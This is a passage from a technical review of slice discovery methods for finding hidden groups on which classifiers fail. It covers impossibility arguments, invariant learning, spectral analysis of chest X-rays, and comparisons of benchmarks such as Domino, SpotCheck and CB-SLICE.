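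Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement using a smaller dictionary and a looser standard that compares only decoders. Across 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run, and 10% in almost none. Longer training reduced that 10% only to about 8%.

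The unstable features were active on 0.18% of words, against 0.44% for the stable ones, and mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many to make up for their rarity. They were not pure noise, though, because different runs placed them in roughly the same region of the embedding but divided that region along different axes.

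The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With a form of TopK close to BehaviorBox's, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already nearly as good. With an L1 penalty, 28% and 47% matched. Gerasimov and colleagues also found L1 autoencoders steadier, but at similar sparsity they reconstructed the embedding less accurately.

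All these tests used the internal embeddings of language models, whereas BehaviorBox combines embeddings with probabilities. But Tjuatja and Neubig noticed the same variation in their own runs. Features with a large probability gap were among those that seemed to overlap more, which is reassuring for the strongest findings.

A convincing label doesn't prove that a feature is real. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. A language model could still write explanations of the features that scored well, even though almost none of the features recurred across runs. But Paulo and Belrose found features with good explanations that appeared in only one run, so a feature that fails to recur may still represent something real that other runs missed.

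The features least likely to recur across runs tend to be the rare ones, so a single run may contain no feature for a small group on which the model fails. Tjuatja and Neubig suggest pooling the features of several runs, which works well if a feature has a fair chance of appearing in each. Five independent runs would miss a feature 3% of the time if it had a 50% chance of appearing in each run, but 77% of the time if it had a 5% chance. Pooling also adds accidental features, each of which needs checking on new data. Keeping only the features that recur removes many of these, but it may also remove the features for rare groups.

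## The case that hidden groups cannot be found without assumptions

Every method described so far can find only certain kinds of group, such as clusters of points, images on one side of a boundary, or images that share a listed concept. Sceptics argue that a better algorithm won't remove these limits, because a model, its inputs and their labels don't determine what the hidden groups are.

### Some grouping always puts every error in one group

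Suppose a model classifies ten photographs of waterbirds and gets three of them wrong:

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Water | Water | Water | Water | Water | Water | Land | Land | Land | Land |
| Camera | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Prediction | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

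Grouping by camera gives a worst-group accuracy of 60%, and grouping by background gives 50%. If photographs 3, 8 and 9 form one group and the rest another, it is zero. A grouping like that exists for any model that makes mistakes:

1. Let $E$ be the set of examples the model gets wrong. The model is imperfect, so $E$ is not empty.
2. Make $E$ one group and all the other examples a second group.
3. Accuracy on $E$ is zero and no accuracy can be lower, so worst-group accuracy is zero.

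*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the problem is unsolvable in theory when neither the training nor the validation data has group labels. If any grouping is allowed, a model with 99% accuracy and one with 51% both have a worst-group accuracy of zero, because the examples each model gets wrong can form a group. Worst-group accuracy therefore can't rank the two models until someone specifies which groupings count.

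The same difficulty affects training methods that try to protect every possible group at once. These methods minimize the model's loss after a hypothetical adversary has given more weight to high-loss examples, up to some limit $\delta$. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that if the loss counts errors and the adversary can reweight single examples, the reweighted loss ranks models in the same order as their ordinary error rates, except where the adversary can push the error to 100%.

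Their formula for an adversary who reweights whole groups helps to explain why. For one way of measuring the limit, and a small enough $\delta$, the reweighted error is

$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p_z (R_z - R)^2},$$

where $R$ is the overall error rate, and $p_z$ and $R_z$ are the share and error rate of group $z$. If every example is its own group, each $R_z$ is 0 or 1 and the formula reduces to $R + \sqrt{\delta R(1-R)}$. With $\delta = 0.5$, any model with 10% error then scores 31%, wherever its errors fall. If the groups are instead two halves of the data, a model that spreads its errors evenly scores 10%, while one that makes them all in one half scores 17%.

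Hu and colleagues therefore let the user define the groups, for example by time and place of data collection. In four tests, they measured error under the worst change in the mix of known subcategories. Reweighting individual examples raised this error above that of standard training, while reweighting the subcategories lowered it by 2.7 to 11.6 points.

### Real groups have structure

The group of photographs 3, 8 and 9 is only a list of past mistakes, so it gives no way to predict what the model will do with an eleventh photograph. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, discuss the same problem in fairness audits, where critics could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. They compare this to overfitting and recommend choosing in advance a class of simply defined groups, such as combinations of recorded attributes.

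Combinations of attributes matter because checking one attribute at a time can miss a large difference. In their example, a classifier accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If race and sex are independent and evenly split, it accepts half of each race and half of each sex, but it accepts either everyone or no one in each combination.

With $d$ yes-or-no attributes there are $2^d$ such groups, but the number of examples needed to check them grows only in proportion to $d$, although very small groups remain hard to measure. Searching through the groups is harder. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as difficult as finding the best-fitting rule in a class when no rule fits perfectly, which can take impractically long in the worst case. Standard learning algorithms often manage it in practice.

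Photographs usually come without such attributes, so slice discovery methods need another restriction. The D3M paper, by Jain and colleagues, gives an impossibility argument but responds that groups of practical interest usually have structure. AUTO-D3M, their method for data without group labels, assumes that the model's predictions for a hidden group depend on different training examples than its predictions for other data.

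Sohoni and colleagues get this restriction from their Gaussian assumption, not from the separability argument that groups with different accuracies must differ in the model's features. That argument doesn't exclude a group containing all the errors in a class, which is more separable than any realistic group because the decision boundary divides it from the rest.

Wrong labels show why some such assumption is necessary. Sohoni and colleagues gave some images random wrong labels and changed GEORGE to discard small clusters. It still beat standard training, by 3 points on digits and 4 on skin lesions, but only when each class had fewer mislabeled images than its smallest group had members. Beyond that, real groups became hard to tell from noise. They didn't run this test on Waterbirds because its smallest group is too rare.

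An attacker can exploit the same confusion. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied training methods that guess which examples belong to a rare group and give them more weight. These methods also gave more weight to examples that an attacker had planted, and in one case raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Defences that remove suspicious examples removed examples from rare groups along with the planted ones, which in one case lowered accuracy on such groups from 55% to 41%.

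### The same data can fit two causal stories

Even if everyone agrees on which groupings count, it may be impossible to tell from the data which feature is the spurious cue. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two imaginary data sources. Each mixes two environments, such as two hospitals or two years, in equal parts, with no record of which example came from which. The examples are images of coloured digits, each labelled 0 or 1. The stable feature, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, is shape in one source and colour in the other.

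| | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| How the label arises | Matches shape 75% of the time | Matches colour 85% of the time |
| Unstable feature in environment 1 | Colour matches the label 80% of the time | Shape matches the label 80% of the time |
| Unstable feature in environment 2 | Colour matches the label 90% of the time | Shape matches the label 70% of the time |
| Combined data | Shape matches 75%, colour 85% | Shape matches 75%, colour 85% |

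In both sources, shape and colour both agree with the label in exactly 63.75% of the images, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. A learning algorithm that receives only the images and labels therefore can't determine which source produced them.

Which feature the model relies on matters once the data change. In a new environment, the unstable feature might match the label only 10% of the time. A model that relies on colour would then drop from 85% accuracy to 10% if shape is the stable feature, while one that relies on shape would drop from 75% to 10% if colour is the stable feature.

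Lin and colleagues tested several methods on images of this kind, with these accuracies in the new environment:

| Method | Has environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from failures gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. EIIL uses a standard model to infer the environments, then looks for features that are stable across them. Both methods need their first model to rely on the spurious cue. Standard training relies on colour here, so EIIL does well when colour is the spurious cue and fails when colour is the stable feature. Only invariant risk minimisation worked in both cases. It looks for features that support the same best classifier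 in every known environment.

The paper also proves more generally that, for any mixture of environments of this kind, a different choice of stable and spurious features could have produced the same distribution of inputs and labels.

Despite this result, a method can find a group where the model currently fails. A model that follows colour is wrong on the 15% of images whose colour doesn't match the label, and a slice discovery method could find those images in either source. If shape is the stable feature, these errors matter because such images could be the majority elsewhere. If colour is the stable feature, the errors are noise that no model could reliably avoid, and training the model to correct them could push it towards shape. The separability argument can't distinguish these cases, because the features and the errors look the same in both.

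### What extra information can settle it

Lin and colleagues restore a unique answer by adding a recorded variable $Z$, such as the time or place of each photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that sorts the examples into environments, choosing the split that makes unstable features look as unstable as possible. It then looks for features that remain stable anyway. Writing $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, the method requires two conditions:

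- For the stable features $X_v$ and every split $\rho$, $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. Once the stable features are known, $Z$ must add nothing about the label.
- For each spurious feature $X_s$, some split $\rho$ gives $H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C$ for a constant $C > 0$. $Z$ must therefore reveal that the feature's relation to the label changes.

In the digit example, the environment number meets both conditions. If shape is stable, knowing the environment removes no uncertainty about the label once the shape is known, but removes 0.014 bits once the colour is known. If colour is stable, it removes none once the colour is known and 0.010 bits once the shape is known. These differences are tiny, but they identify the correct feature in each case.

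The ZIN paper proves that, under mild further assumptions, the conditions are both sufficient and necessary for ZIN to work. It also shows that splitting the data freely by inputs and labels can't replace $Z$. For example, such a split could put every image whose shape matches the label in one environment and the rest in another. Shape, a stable feature, would then look unstable because it would always match the label in the first environment and never in the second.

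Side information can help on real photographs. In a CelebA task, the model had to recognise smiles in data where smiling was correlated with gender. Standard training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. ZIN did no better with one recorded attribute, youth, but reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, without using gender labels. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given the true environments, reached 75.0%.

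Later work has not removed the need for an assumption. In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) prove a similar impossibility for graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. They then assume that the stable and spurious parts never have equally strong links to the label, and say that this resolves the ZIN counterexample. But both digit sources meet that assumption, since the two links differ in strength in every environment, and the sources' combined data are still identical. Their method also needs a helper model that relies on the spurious part, much as EIIL does.

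Environment labels are not always enough either. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, show that the stable features can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data, if the spurious features don't differ between environments. In one of their models, halving the difference between environments roughly quadruples the number of examples an algorithm needs. They also construct cases that an exhaustive search could solve but no fast algorithm could, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume.

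### Training may discard what causes the failure

A classifier may learn to ignore details that don't help it predict the label, such as a scanner's noise pattern. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that clusters in a network's features can therefore miss differences in image acquisition that harm its accuracy. They searched the images' frequency spectra instead.

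A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine detail and noise. For each frequency $r$, the researchers averaged the strength of the waves over all directions:

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{|\Omega(r)|}\sum_{(u,v)\in\Omega(r)} |F(u,v)|,$$

where $F$ is the Fourier transform and $\Omega(r)$ is the set of waves with frequency $r$. They compared these profiles by correlation, which depends on a profile's shape and ignores overall brightness and contrast.

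The team trained separate classifiers for three lung conditions, each on 39,000 X-rays from CheXpert, an American collection, and tested them on that collection and three others. When the team pooled the test images and divided them into 2 to 10 clusters by profile, performance varied more between clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and class proportions, sometimes almost twice as much.

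Next, they let an algorithm merge similar profiles step by step within each collection, and combined all the clusters of fewer than 10 images into one outlier group. The AUC for the whole test set and for the outlier group was:

| Condition | PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) | 0.848, outliers 0.776 | 0.765, outliers 0.575 | 0.793, outliers 0.772 |
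| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.888, outliers 0.931 | 0.739, outliers 0.530 | 0.778, outliers 0.737 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.920, outliers 0.956 | 0.787, outliers 0.660 | 0.835, outliers 0.645 |

Performance was worse on the outliers in seven of the nine cases and better in two. On average, the AUC for outliers was 0.09 lower than the overall figure, compared with drops of about 0.02 and 0.03 for images that two existing outlier detectors picked out. For pleural effusion in the NIH collection, the outliers' AUC was 0.645, while grouping by age, sex or direction of the X-ray gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863.

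These results suggest that frequency profiles contain useful information about failures, but they don't show that embedding clusters miss it, because the researchers never clustered the networks' features on the same images. They also didn't retest the weak groups on new X-rays, and the outlier groups are probably small, since the test sets contained only 400 to 1,386 images. An outlier group also combines many small clusters with different profiles, so its members may have nothing in common except being unusual. The researchers looked at example images and found no obvious visual explanation for the differences in performance.

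Taken literally, the invariance objection conflicts with the separability argument, because a scanner's noise can't change the prediction without changing the features. But the changed features may not show that noise was the cause. Suppose noise hides the fluid around a lung, and the network gives the X-ray the same features as a healthy patient's X-ray. The image then lies apart from correctly diagnosed cases of fluid, but it may lie among cases the network missed for other reasons. Clustering could find a group of missed diagnoses without separating the noisy X-rays from the rest.

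Networks keep some information that their labels don't require. Yang and colleagues trained a network on five classes made by merging ten, and could still recover the original ten from it. They found that the original classes formed clusters early in training, before the merged labels pulled them together, and that traces of these clusters remained even after 1,000 passes through the data. But a network needs different visual cues to recognise an airplane and a dog, even if they share a label, whereas its task may not require it to represent images from two scanners differently.

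The objection is more serious when the failure has not happened yet. In the chest X-ray study, accuracy on the outliers in the CheXpert test set was about the same as on the other images, and the large drops appeared only in the other collections. The separability argument doesn't cover a group on which accuracy is still normal in the original test images.

### What each method assumes in place of labels

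Each method avoids the need for group labels by assuming something about the hidden groups or the model:

| Method | Assumption | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Each group forms a Gaussian cloud in the model's features | A rare group that overlaps a common one |
| Spotlight | A weak group fills a compact region and exceeds a minimum size | A group below that size |
| Domino | Each group forms a Gaussian cloud in an outside embedding, with similar labels and predictions throughout | A group that the outside network doesn't represent |
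| Failure directions | A straight boundary separates a class's mistakes from its correct predictions | A second, unrelated failure in the same class |
| CB-SLICE | The concept list is complete and its labels are correct | A group whose defining attribute is not on the list |
| AUTO-D3M | Predictions on the group depend on different training examples | A group that relies on the same examples as the rest |
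| EIIL and learning from failures | The first model relies on the spurious cue | The spurious cue, if the first model relies on the stable feature |
| ZIN | Side information tracks every spurious cue and adds nothing to the stable features | A cue that changes independently of the side information |
| Frequency profiles | Failures go with unusual or shared spectra | A failure that depends on what the image shows |

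Users can test some of these assumptions, for example by using cross-validation to test the assumption of a straight boundary. But no test on the images and labels alone can show that a concept list is complete, because the missing concept may be one nobody has recorded. Similarly, Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can verify the conditions on ZIN's side information without making further assumptions.

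## How often discovered slices match known groups

Researchers test a method on groups they already know, because they can't check its assumptions against a group that is truly hidden. They take a dataset with detailed labels, choose a group such as waterbirds on land, and train a model that does badly on it. They then run the method without the group labels and compare the slices it finds with the group.

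### Three ways to score a match

Suppose a test set contains two weak groups, 40 waterbirds on land and 20 landbirds on water, and a method returns three slices, ranked in this order:

| Slice | Images | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Other images | Ten most typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 10 waterbirds on land |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 9 landbirds on water, 1 other |
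| 3 | 18 | 16 | 0 | 2 | 9 waterbirds on land, 1 other |

Precision-at-10 matches each known group to the slice whose ten most typical members include the most images from that group. Waterbirds on land match slice 1 (10 of 10) and landbirds on water match slice 2 (9 of 10), so the average is 0.95. Because the score uses only the ten most typical members, a slice can score well despite containing many unrelated images, as slice 2 does with 18. Extra slices can't lower the score and may raise it, because each is another chance of a good match.

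Plumb and colleagues introduced a discovery rate that considers whole slices. A slice $S_k$ belongs to a group $G$ if at least 80% of its images come from $G$. The coverage of $G$ is the share of its images that those slices contain between them:

$$\text{coverage}(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\;\Big|\,G \cap \bigcup_{k\,:\,|S_k \cap G| \,\ge\, 0.8\,|S_k|} S_k\Big|.$$

The discovery rate is the share of known groups with coverage of at least 80%. Slices 1 and 3 belong to the waterbirds on land and contain 34 of the 40 examples in that group, or 85%, so the method found it. Only 40% of slice 2 is landbirds on water, so that slice belongs to neither group. The method found one of the two groups, so the discovery rate is 0.5.

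The false discovery rate is the share of slices that belong to no known group, here one in three. Plumb and colleagues count only as many top-ranked slices as the discovery rate requires, which here is all three. The rate makes sense only if the researchers know every weak group, because otherwise a slice that reveals an unrecorded weakness counts as false.

The coverage requirement guards against conclusions that are too narrow. In some of Domino's published examples, the weak groups were people with glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people, but the slices showed men with glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women. Such slices can have perfect precision-at-10, but Plumb and colleagues point out that they might lead a user to wrongly conclude that the model was biased by gender.

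### Domino's benchmark

In 2022, Eyuboglu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,235 trained classifiers for photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created the weak groups in three ways:

- For rare groups, they reduced one subclass to between 1% and 10% of its class.
- For spurious cues, they selected training data in which the label and another attribute had a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8. The weak group consists of the examples where the two disagree.
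- For noisy labels, they gave between 1% and 30% of one subclass the wrong label.

The benchmark included only classifiers that were more than 10 points less accurate on the known group than elsewhere. The team fitted each slice discovery method on validation data and scored its slices on separate test data.

Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. Stanford AI Lab wrote in its account of the work that there was "still a long way to go".

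Wang and colleagues later used the same classifiers to compare Domino with InfEmbed, their method based on the influence of training examples. They reported average precision-at-10 for each type of group and data:

| Data | Cause of weakness | Classifiers | Domino | InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Rarity | 177 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Photographs | Spurious cue | 520 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Photographs | Noisy labels | 287 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
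| Chest X-rays | Rarity | 15 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Chest X-rays | Spurious cue | 176 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Chest X-rays | Noisy labels | 30 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Brain recordings | Rarity | 10 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Brain recordings | Spurious cue | 10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Brain recordings | Noisy labels | 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Domino scored lowest on rare groups in photographs and X-rays. Eyuboglu and colleagues say rare groups are generally difficult because they contain few examples. The results for brain recordings come from only ten classifiers per cause.

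Scores for rare groups and spurious cues are hard to compare because guessing can score much higher on spurious cues. Ten random images from a class would score at most 0.1 on a rare group. For a spurious cue, if the label and the cue are each evenly split, they conflict in 40% of images at a correlation of 0.2, so ten random images would score about 0.4. At a correlation of 0.8, they would score about 0.1. Domino's 0.40 on rare photographs may therefore be further above chance than its 0.45 on spurious cues.

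A simple method that returns the cells of the confusion matrix, with no embedding, beat Domino's mixture model on photographs with a spurious cue. This makes sense when the cue strongly affects accuracy. Suppose 80 images in a class contain the cue and the model gets 95% of them right, while 20 lack it and the model gets half of them right. The model then makes 4 errors on the first group and 10 on the second, so 71% of its errors come from images without the cue. Spurious cues account for 706 of the benchmark's 1,235 classifiers, so much of the benchmark tests a problem that may not need slice discovery.

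Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated classifiers by drawing predictions at random. The predictions were right 40% of the time inside the weak group and 75% of the time outside it (80% for medical data). With its image-text embeddings, Domino had an average precision-at-10 of 0.57 on photographs, 0.77 on X-rays and 0.70 on brain recordings. Methods often scored higher on simulated classifiers than on trained ones. Trained classifiers tend to have smaller accuracy gaps, and they may have other weak groups that nobody labelled, which the benchmark counts as misses if a method returns them.

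### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues wanted a test in which they knew every weak group. This isn't practical with real photographs, because nobody can list every attribute that some of them share, so their benchmark, SpotCheck, generates simple pictures of shapes and text that vary in size, colour, texture and background. The model has to decide whether a picture contains a square.

Five to seven features define each weak group, for example pictures with an orange striped square and some text on a speckled background. The team gave every training picture in the group the wrong label but labelled the test pictures correctly. The trained models were almost always wrong inside the weak groups and about 99% accurate outside them, which rules out other large weaknesses. The benchmark has 100 such models with one to three weak groups each, and a method may return up to ten slices.

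The team repeated the test on real photographs from COCO, a collection with labels for everyday objects. The models detected animals, vehicles or furniture, and the weak groups were sets such as zebras or elephants with people. The team lowered the thresholds to 50% for a slice's purity and 50% for a group's coverage. In a smaller test on bird photographs from another collection, OpenImages, they lowered the coverage threshold to 30%.

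The comparison included Barlow, which trains a decision tree on features from a network that is resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. The average results were:

| Method | SpotCheck, discovery rate | SpotCheck, false discovery rate | COCO, discovery rate | OpenImages, discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
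| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Every method found far fewer groups on COCO than on SpotCheck, even with the looser requirements. PlaneSpot, the method developed by Plumb and colleagues, performed best but still found fewer than half of the COCO groups. They warn against treating the SpotCheck figures as estimates for realistic data.

Wang and colleagues reran part of SpotCheck and reported a discovery rate of 0.91 for InfEmbed and 0.85 for PlaneSpot. The 0.06 difference is smaller than the 0.09 uncertainty they give for InfEmbed's rate, and InfEmbed also had a higher false discovery rate (0.15 versus 0.07).

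### Models with several weak groups

On SpotCheck, the discovery rate, which is the share of known groups that a method finds, fell for all four methods as the number of groups in a model rose from one to three, and the false discovery rate increased. The discovery rate generally fell on COCO too. Plumb and colleagues conclude that results from earlier benchmarks such as Domino's, which tested one planted group at a time, may have been too optimistic.

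Much of the fall happens because methods merge groups. If a slice contains 20 pictures from one weak group and 20 from another, and the model gets all 40 wrong, the slice is useful because it captures real failures. But it is only 50% pure for either group, so SpotCheck counts neither as found. A user might also look for a single cause when there are two.

Among the groups that PlaneSpot missed, an average of 57% of the pictures were in merged slices of this kind, compared with 39% for Barlow, 36% for Domino and 33% for Spotlight. The team examined ten models for which merging explained most of PlaneSpot's failures. In eight, a person could easily see the weak groups as separate patches on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, so the clustering algorithm missed a distinction that the embedding contained.

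More specific groups are harder to find because they are smaller. In SpotCheck, each additional feature roughly halves a group, so five features leave about one picture in 32 and seven leave about one in 128. Spotlight was the only method there that did not get worse as the groups became more specific. On COCO, all four methods found specific groups, such as elephants with people, less often than broader ones, such as zebras.

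Spotlight's results also depend on its minimum slice size. Minimums of 1% and 2% of the data gave the same average discovery rate during tuning (0.88), but they differed considerably in how well they found groups at each level of specificity. Finding both the large and small groups where a model fails may therefore require more than one setting.

### The 2026 comparison

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE, which clusters a model's mistakes by named concepts, with five other methods on four datasets. Each dataset has two known weak groups:

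- Waterbirds has waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.
- CelebA, here with the task of telling men from women, has blond men and women with heavy makeup.
- MetaShift has cats outdoors and dogs indoors.
- MNIST-Sum, in which the model adds two handwritten digits, has pairs of 1s without the usual red tint and pairs of 2s.

They reported precision-at-10 and also the share of the whole matched slice that comes from the group. In the bird example above, this second score would be 0.90 for slice 1 and 0.40 for slice 2, an average of 0.65. The table gives both scores, in that order, for concept bottleneck models with sequential training:

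| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78, 0.70 | 0.92, 0.66 | 0.82, 0.76 | 0.95, 0.90 |
| Domino | 0.72, 0.17 | 0.63, 0.45 | 0.70, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.20 |
| GEORGE | 0.22, 0.13 | 0.49, 0.17 | 0.83, 0.69 | 0.17, 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.51 | 0.60, 0.49 | 0.50, 0.56 |
| Spotlight | 0.05, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.09 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.01 |
| K-means | 0.11, 0.03 | 0.17, 0.13 | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.05, 0.08 |

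On Waterbirds, 72% of the ten most typical images in Domino's matched slices came from the known groups, but only 17% of all the images in those slices did. Someone who looked at only the ten most typical images would greatly overestimate how well a slice matches a known group.

CB-SLICE leads on both scores in every dataset except MetaShift, where GEORGE ties it on precision-at-10. Some of this lead comes from clustering only the images the model got wrong. The paper's accuracies and group sizes imply that the Waterbirds model made about 115 mistakes on 3,696 validation images. About 31 of these were landbirds, and 28 of those had water backgrounds, so returning all the misclassified landbirds would give a slice about 90% pure. The misclassified waterbirds are a harder case, because only 23 of about 84 (27%) had land backgrounds.

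These two slices average 0.59. CB-SLICE scores higher, at 0.78 and 0.70, so its concepts do add something. But 0.59 is far above the scores of GEORGE, HiBug2, Spotlight and k-means, and above Domino's 0.17 for whole slices. The same calculation for MetaShift gives 0.61. The comparison did not include this baseline, although the 2022 Domino paper had already shown how well it does on spurious cues.

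When the team tested the other methods on ordinary networks, which CB-SLICE can't use, Domino had the highest precision-at-10 on three of the four datasets, with scores from 0.53 to 0.75. On Waterbirds, though, only 5% of the images in its matched slices came from the known groups. The two groups make up 1.2% and 4.2% of the validation images, so the slices were only slightly purer than a random sample.

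### Why the rankings change

Spotlight came second on SpotCheck and near the bottom in the 2026 comparison. Domino did worse than Spotlight on SpotCheck but much better on COCO. Part of the reason is that Domino uses CLIP embeddings, which probably represent photographs better than artificial shapes. When Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP with the model's own features and kept the same clustering algorithm, Domino's discovery rate on SpotCheck rose from 0.64 to 0.80, about the same as Spotlight's 0.79.

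The number of slices also affects the results, because having more slices allows each to be purer and gives a method more chances to match a group. Konforti and colleagues chose this number using the silhouette score for Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and k-means, but using the accuracy of its own helper classifiers for CB-SLICE, which probably favoured CB-SLICE. In the sequential CelebA test, CB-SLICE got 16 slices and Domino got two instead of its usual 25, although one of the weak groups was only 182 blond men in a validation set of 19,867 faces.

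Other settings can change a score just as much. In Plumb and colleagues' tuning runs, Domino's discovery rate ranged from 0.48 to 0.72 depending on how much weight it gave to labels and predictions. PlaneSpot's rose from 0.57 to 0.95 once it took the model's confidence into account. The team tuned one main setting per method using 20 models whose weak groups they knew. Users looking for hidden groups don't have such models, so their results could be closer to the lower figures.

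Researchers who compare these methods have usually designed one of them. Domino came out ahead in its own paper, as did PlaneSpot, InfEmbed and CB-SLICE in theirs. Even honest comparisons would tend to produce this pattern, because researchers rarely publish a method that loses. But researchers also know their own method best and often have to adapt the others. Konforti and colleagues changed HiBug2 to search across all classes at once, because searching each class separately gave slices too small to score. When Zhang and colleagues tested GH-ESD against HiBug2, they gave HiBug2 a newer language model to avoid underestimating it.

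Concept lists can also include the concepts that define the known groups, as CB-SLICE's did for Waterbirds and MNIST-Sum. GEORGE had no such list, and Domino used the list only to describe slices. But the list can't explain all of CB-SLICE's lead, because HiBug2 received the same concepts with their correct labels and still scored only 0.20 on Waterbirds.

CB-SLICE's precision-at-10 on Waterbirds for the sequential model barely changed with a different network as the concept encoder, going from 0.78 to 0.79. Domino's fell from 0.72 to 0.51, and HiBug2's rose from 0.20 to 0.39, so the order of the other methods depends partly on the model under test.

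### Planted weaknesses and unknown groups

A planted weakness may be easier to find than a natural one. SpotCheck's models are wrong on nearly every picture in a weak group because they learned from wrong labels, whereas a real model more often does somewhat worse on a group than on other pictures. Plumb and colleagues tried less extreme ways of creating weak groups, testing each on 50 models. When they gave half of a group's training pictures the wrong label, 36 models learned the intended weaknesses. With 30% wrong labels, only five did. When they left the group out of training, none did.

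Domino's benchmark is more realistic in this respect, since it includes groups on which the model performs poorly because they are rare. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that groups were especially hard to discover when the cause of the poor performance was slight, which is also when a team is least likely to notice the problem by other means.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark uses groups that experts defined from real models' mistakes, rather than planted weaknesses. The team argues that datasets like Waterbirds miss the complexity of real failures, such as those caused by one object hiding another. However, the benchmark can contain only patterns that the experts noticed.

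Even if we know all of a model's errors, there may be more than one reasonable way to group them. Suppose a model fails on every photograph taken at night or in snow. Suppose also that half of all photographs are taken at night and half in snow, independently. One researcher could record the weak groups as "night" and "snow by day", and another as "snow" and "night without snow". Both lists cover the same photographs. But if the benchmark used the first list and a method returned the second, the method's discovery rate would be zero, because "snow" is only 50% pure for either recorded group and "night without snow" covers only half of "night". Plumb and colleagues excluded such ambiguous cases from SpotCheck, but they can occur in real data.

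Benchmark scores also don't count the discovery of a group that nobody recorded, such as the barred 7s that GEORGE found among handwritten digits. For this reason, Plumb and colleagues could not calculate a false discovery rate on COCO, and Konforti and colleagues judged the slices that matched no known group only by looking at examples. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) reports a human evaluation of whether people interpret slices correctly, which is a separate question.

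Finally, every benchmark is built so that the data a method searches contain the weak group. InfEmbed can detect a kind of error only if the validation set includes it, which Wang and colleagues list as a major limitation. The same is true of any method that looks for slices among existing examples, so a high recovery rate gives no information about groups that are missing from a team's own data.

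## Whether a discovered slice is a true weakness

In a benchmark, researchers have already checked that the model does badly on the recorded groups. Outside a benchmark, a user looks at a slice, decides what its images have in common, and concludes that the model does badly on all images of that kind. This conclusion can be wrong even if the slice is coherent and the model misclassifies every image in it.

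### Slices that contain only the mistakes

Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of images of "zebras with people". In a dataset with 100 such images, it gets ten wrong. A method that searches for high error may return just those ten, which makes the model look 0% accurate on a group where it is 90% accurate.

The group's true error rate also depends on the images that the slice leaves out. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, give a formula that amounts to

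$$e_{\text{group}} = r\,e_{\text{in}} + (1-r)\,e_{\text{out}},$$

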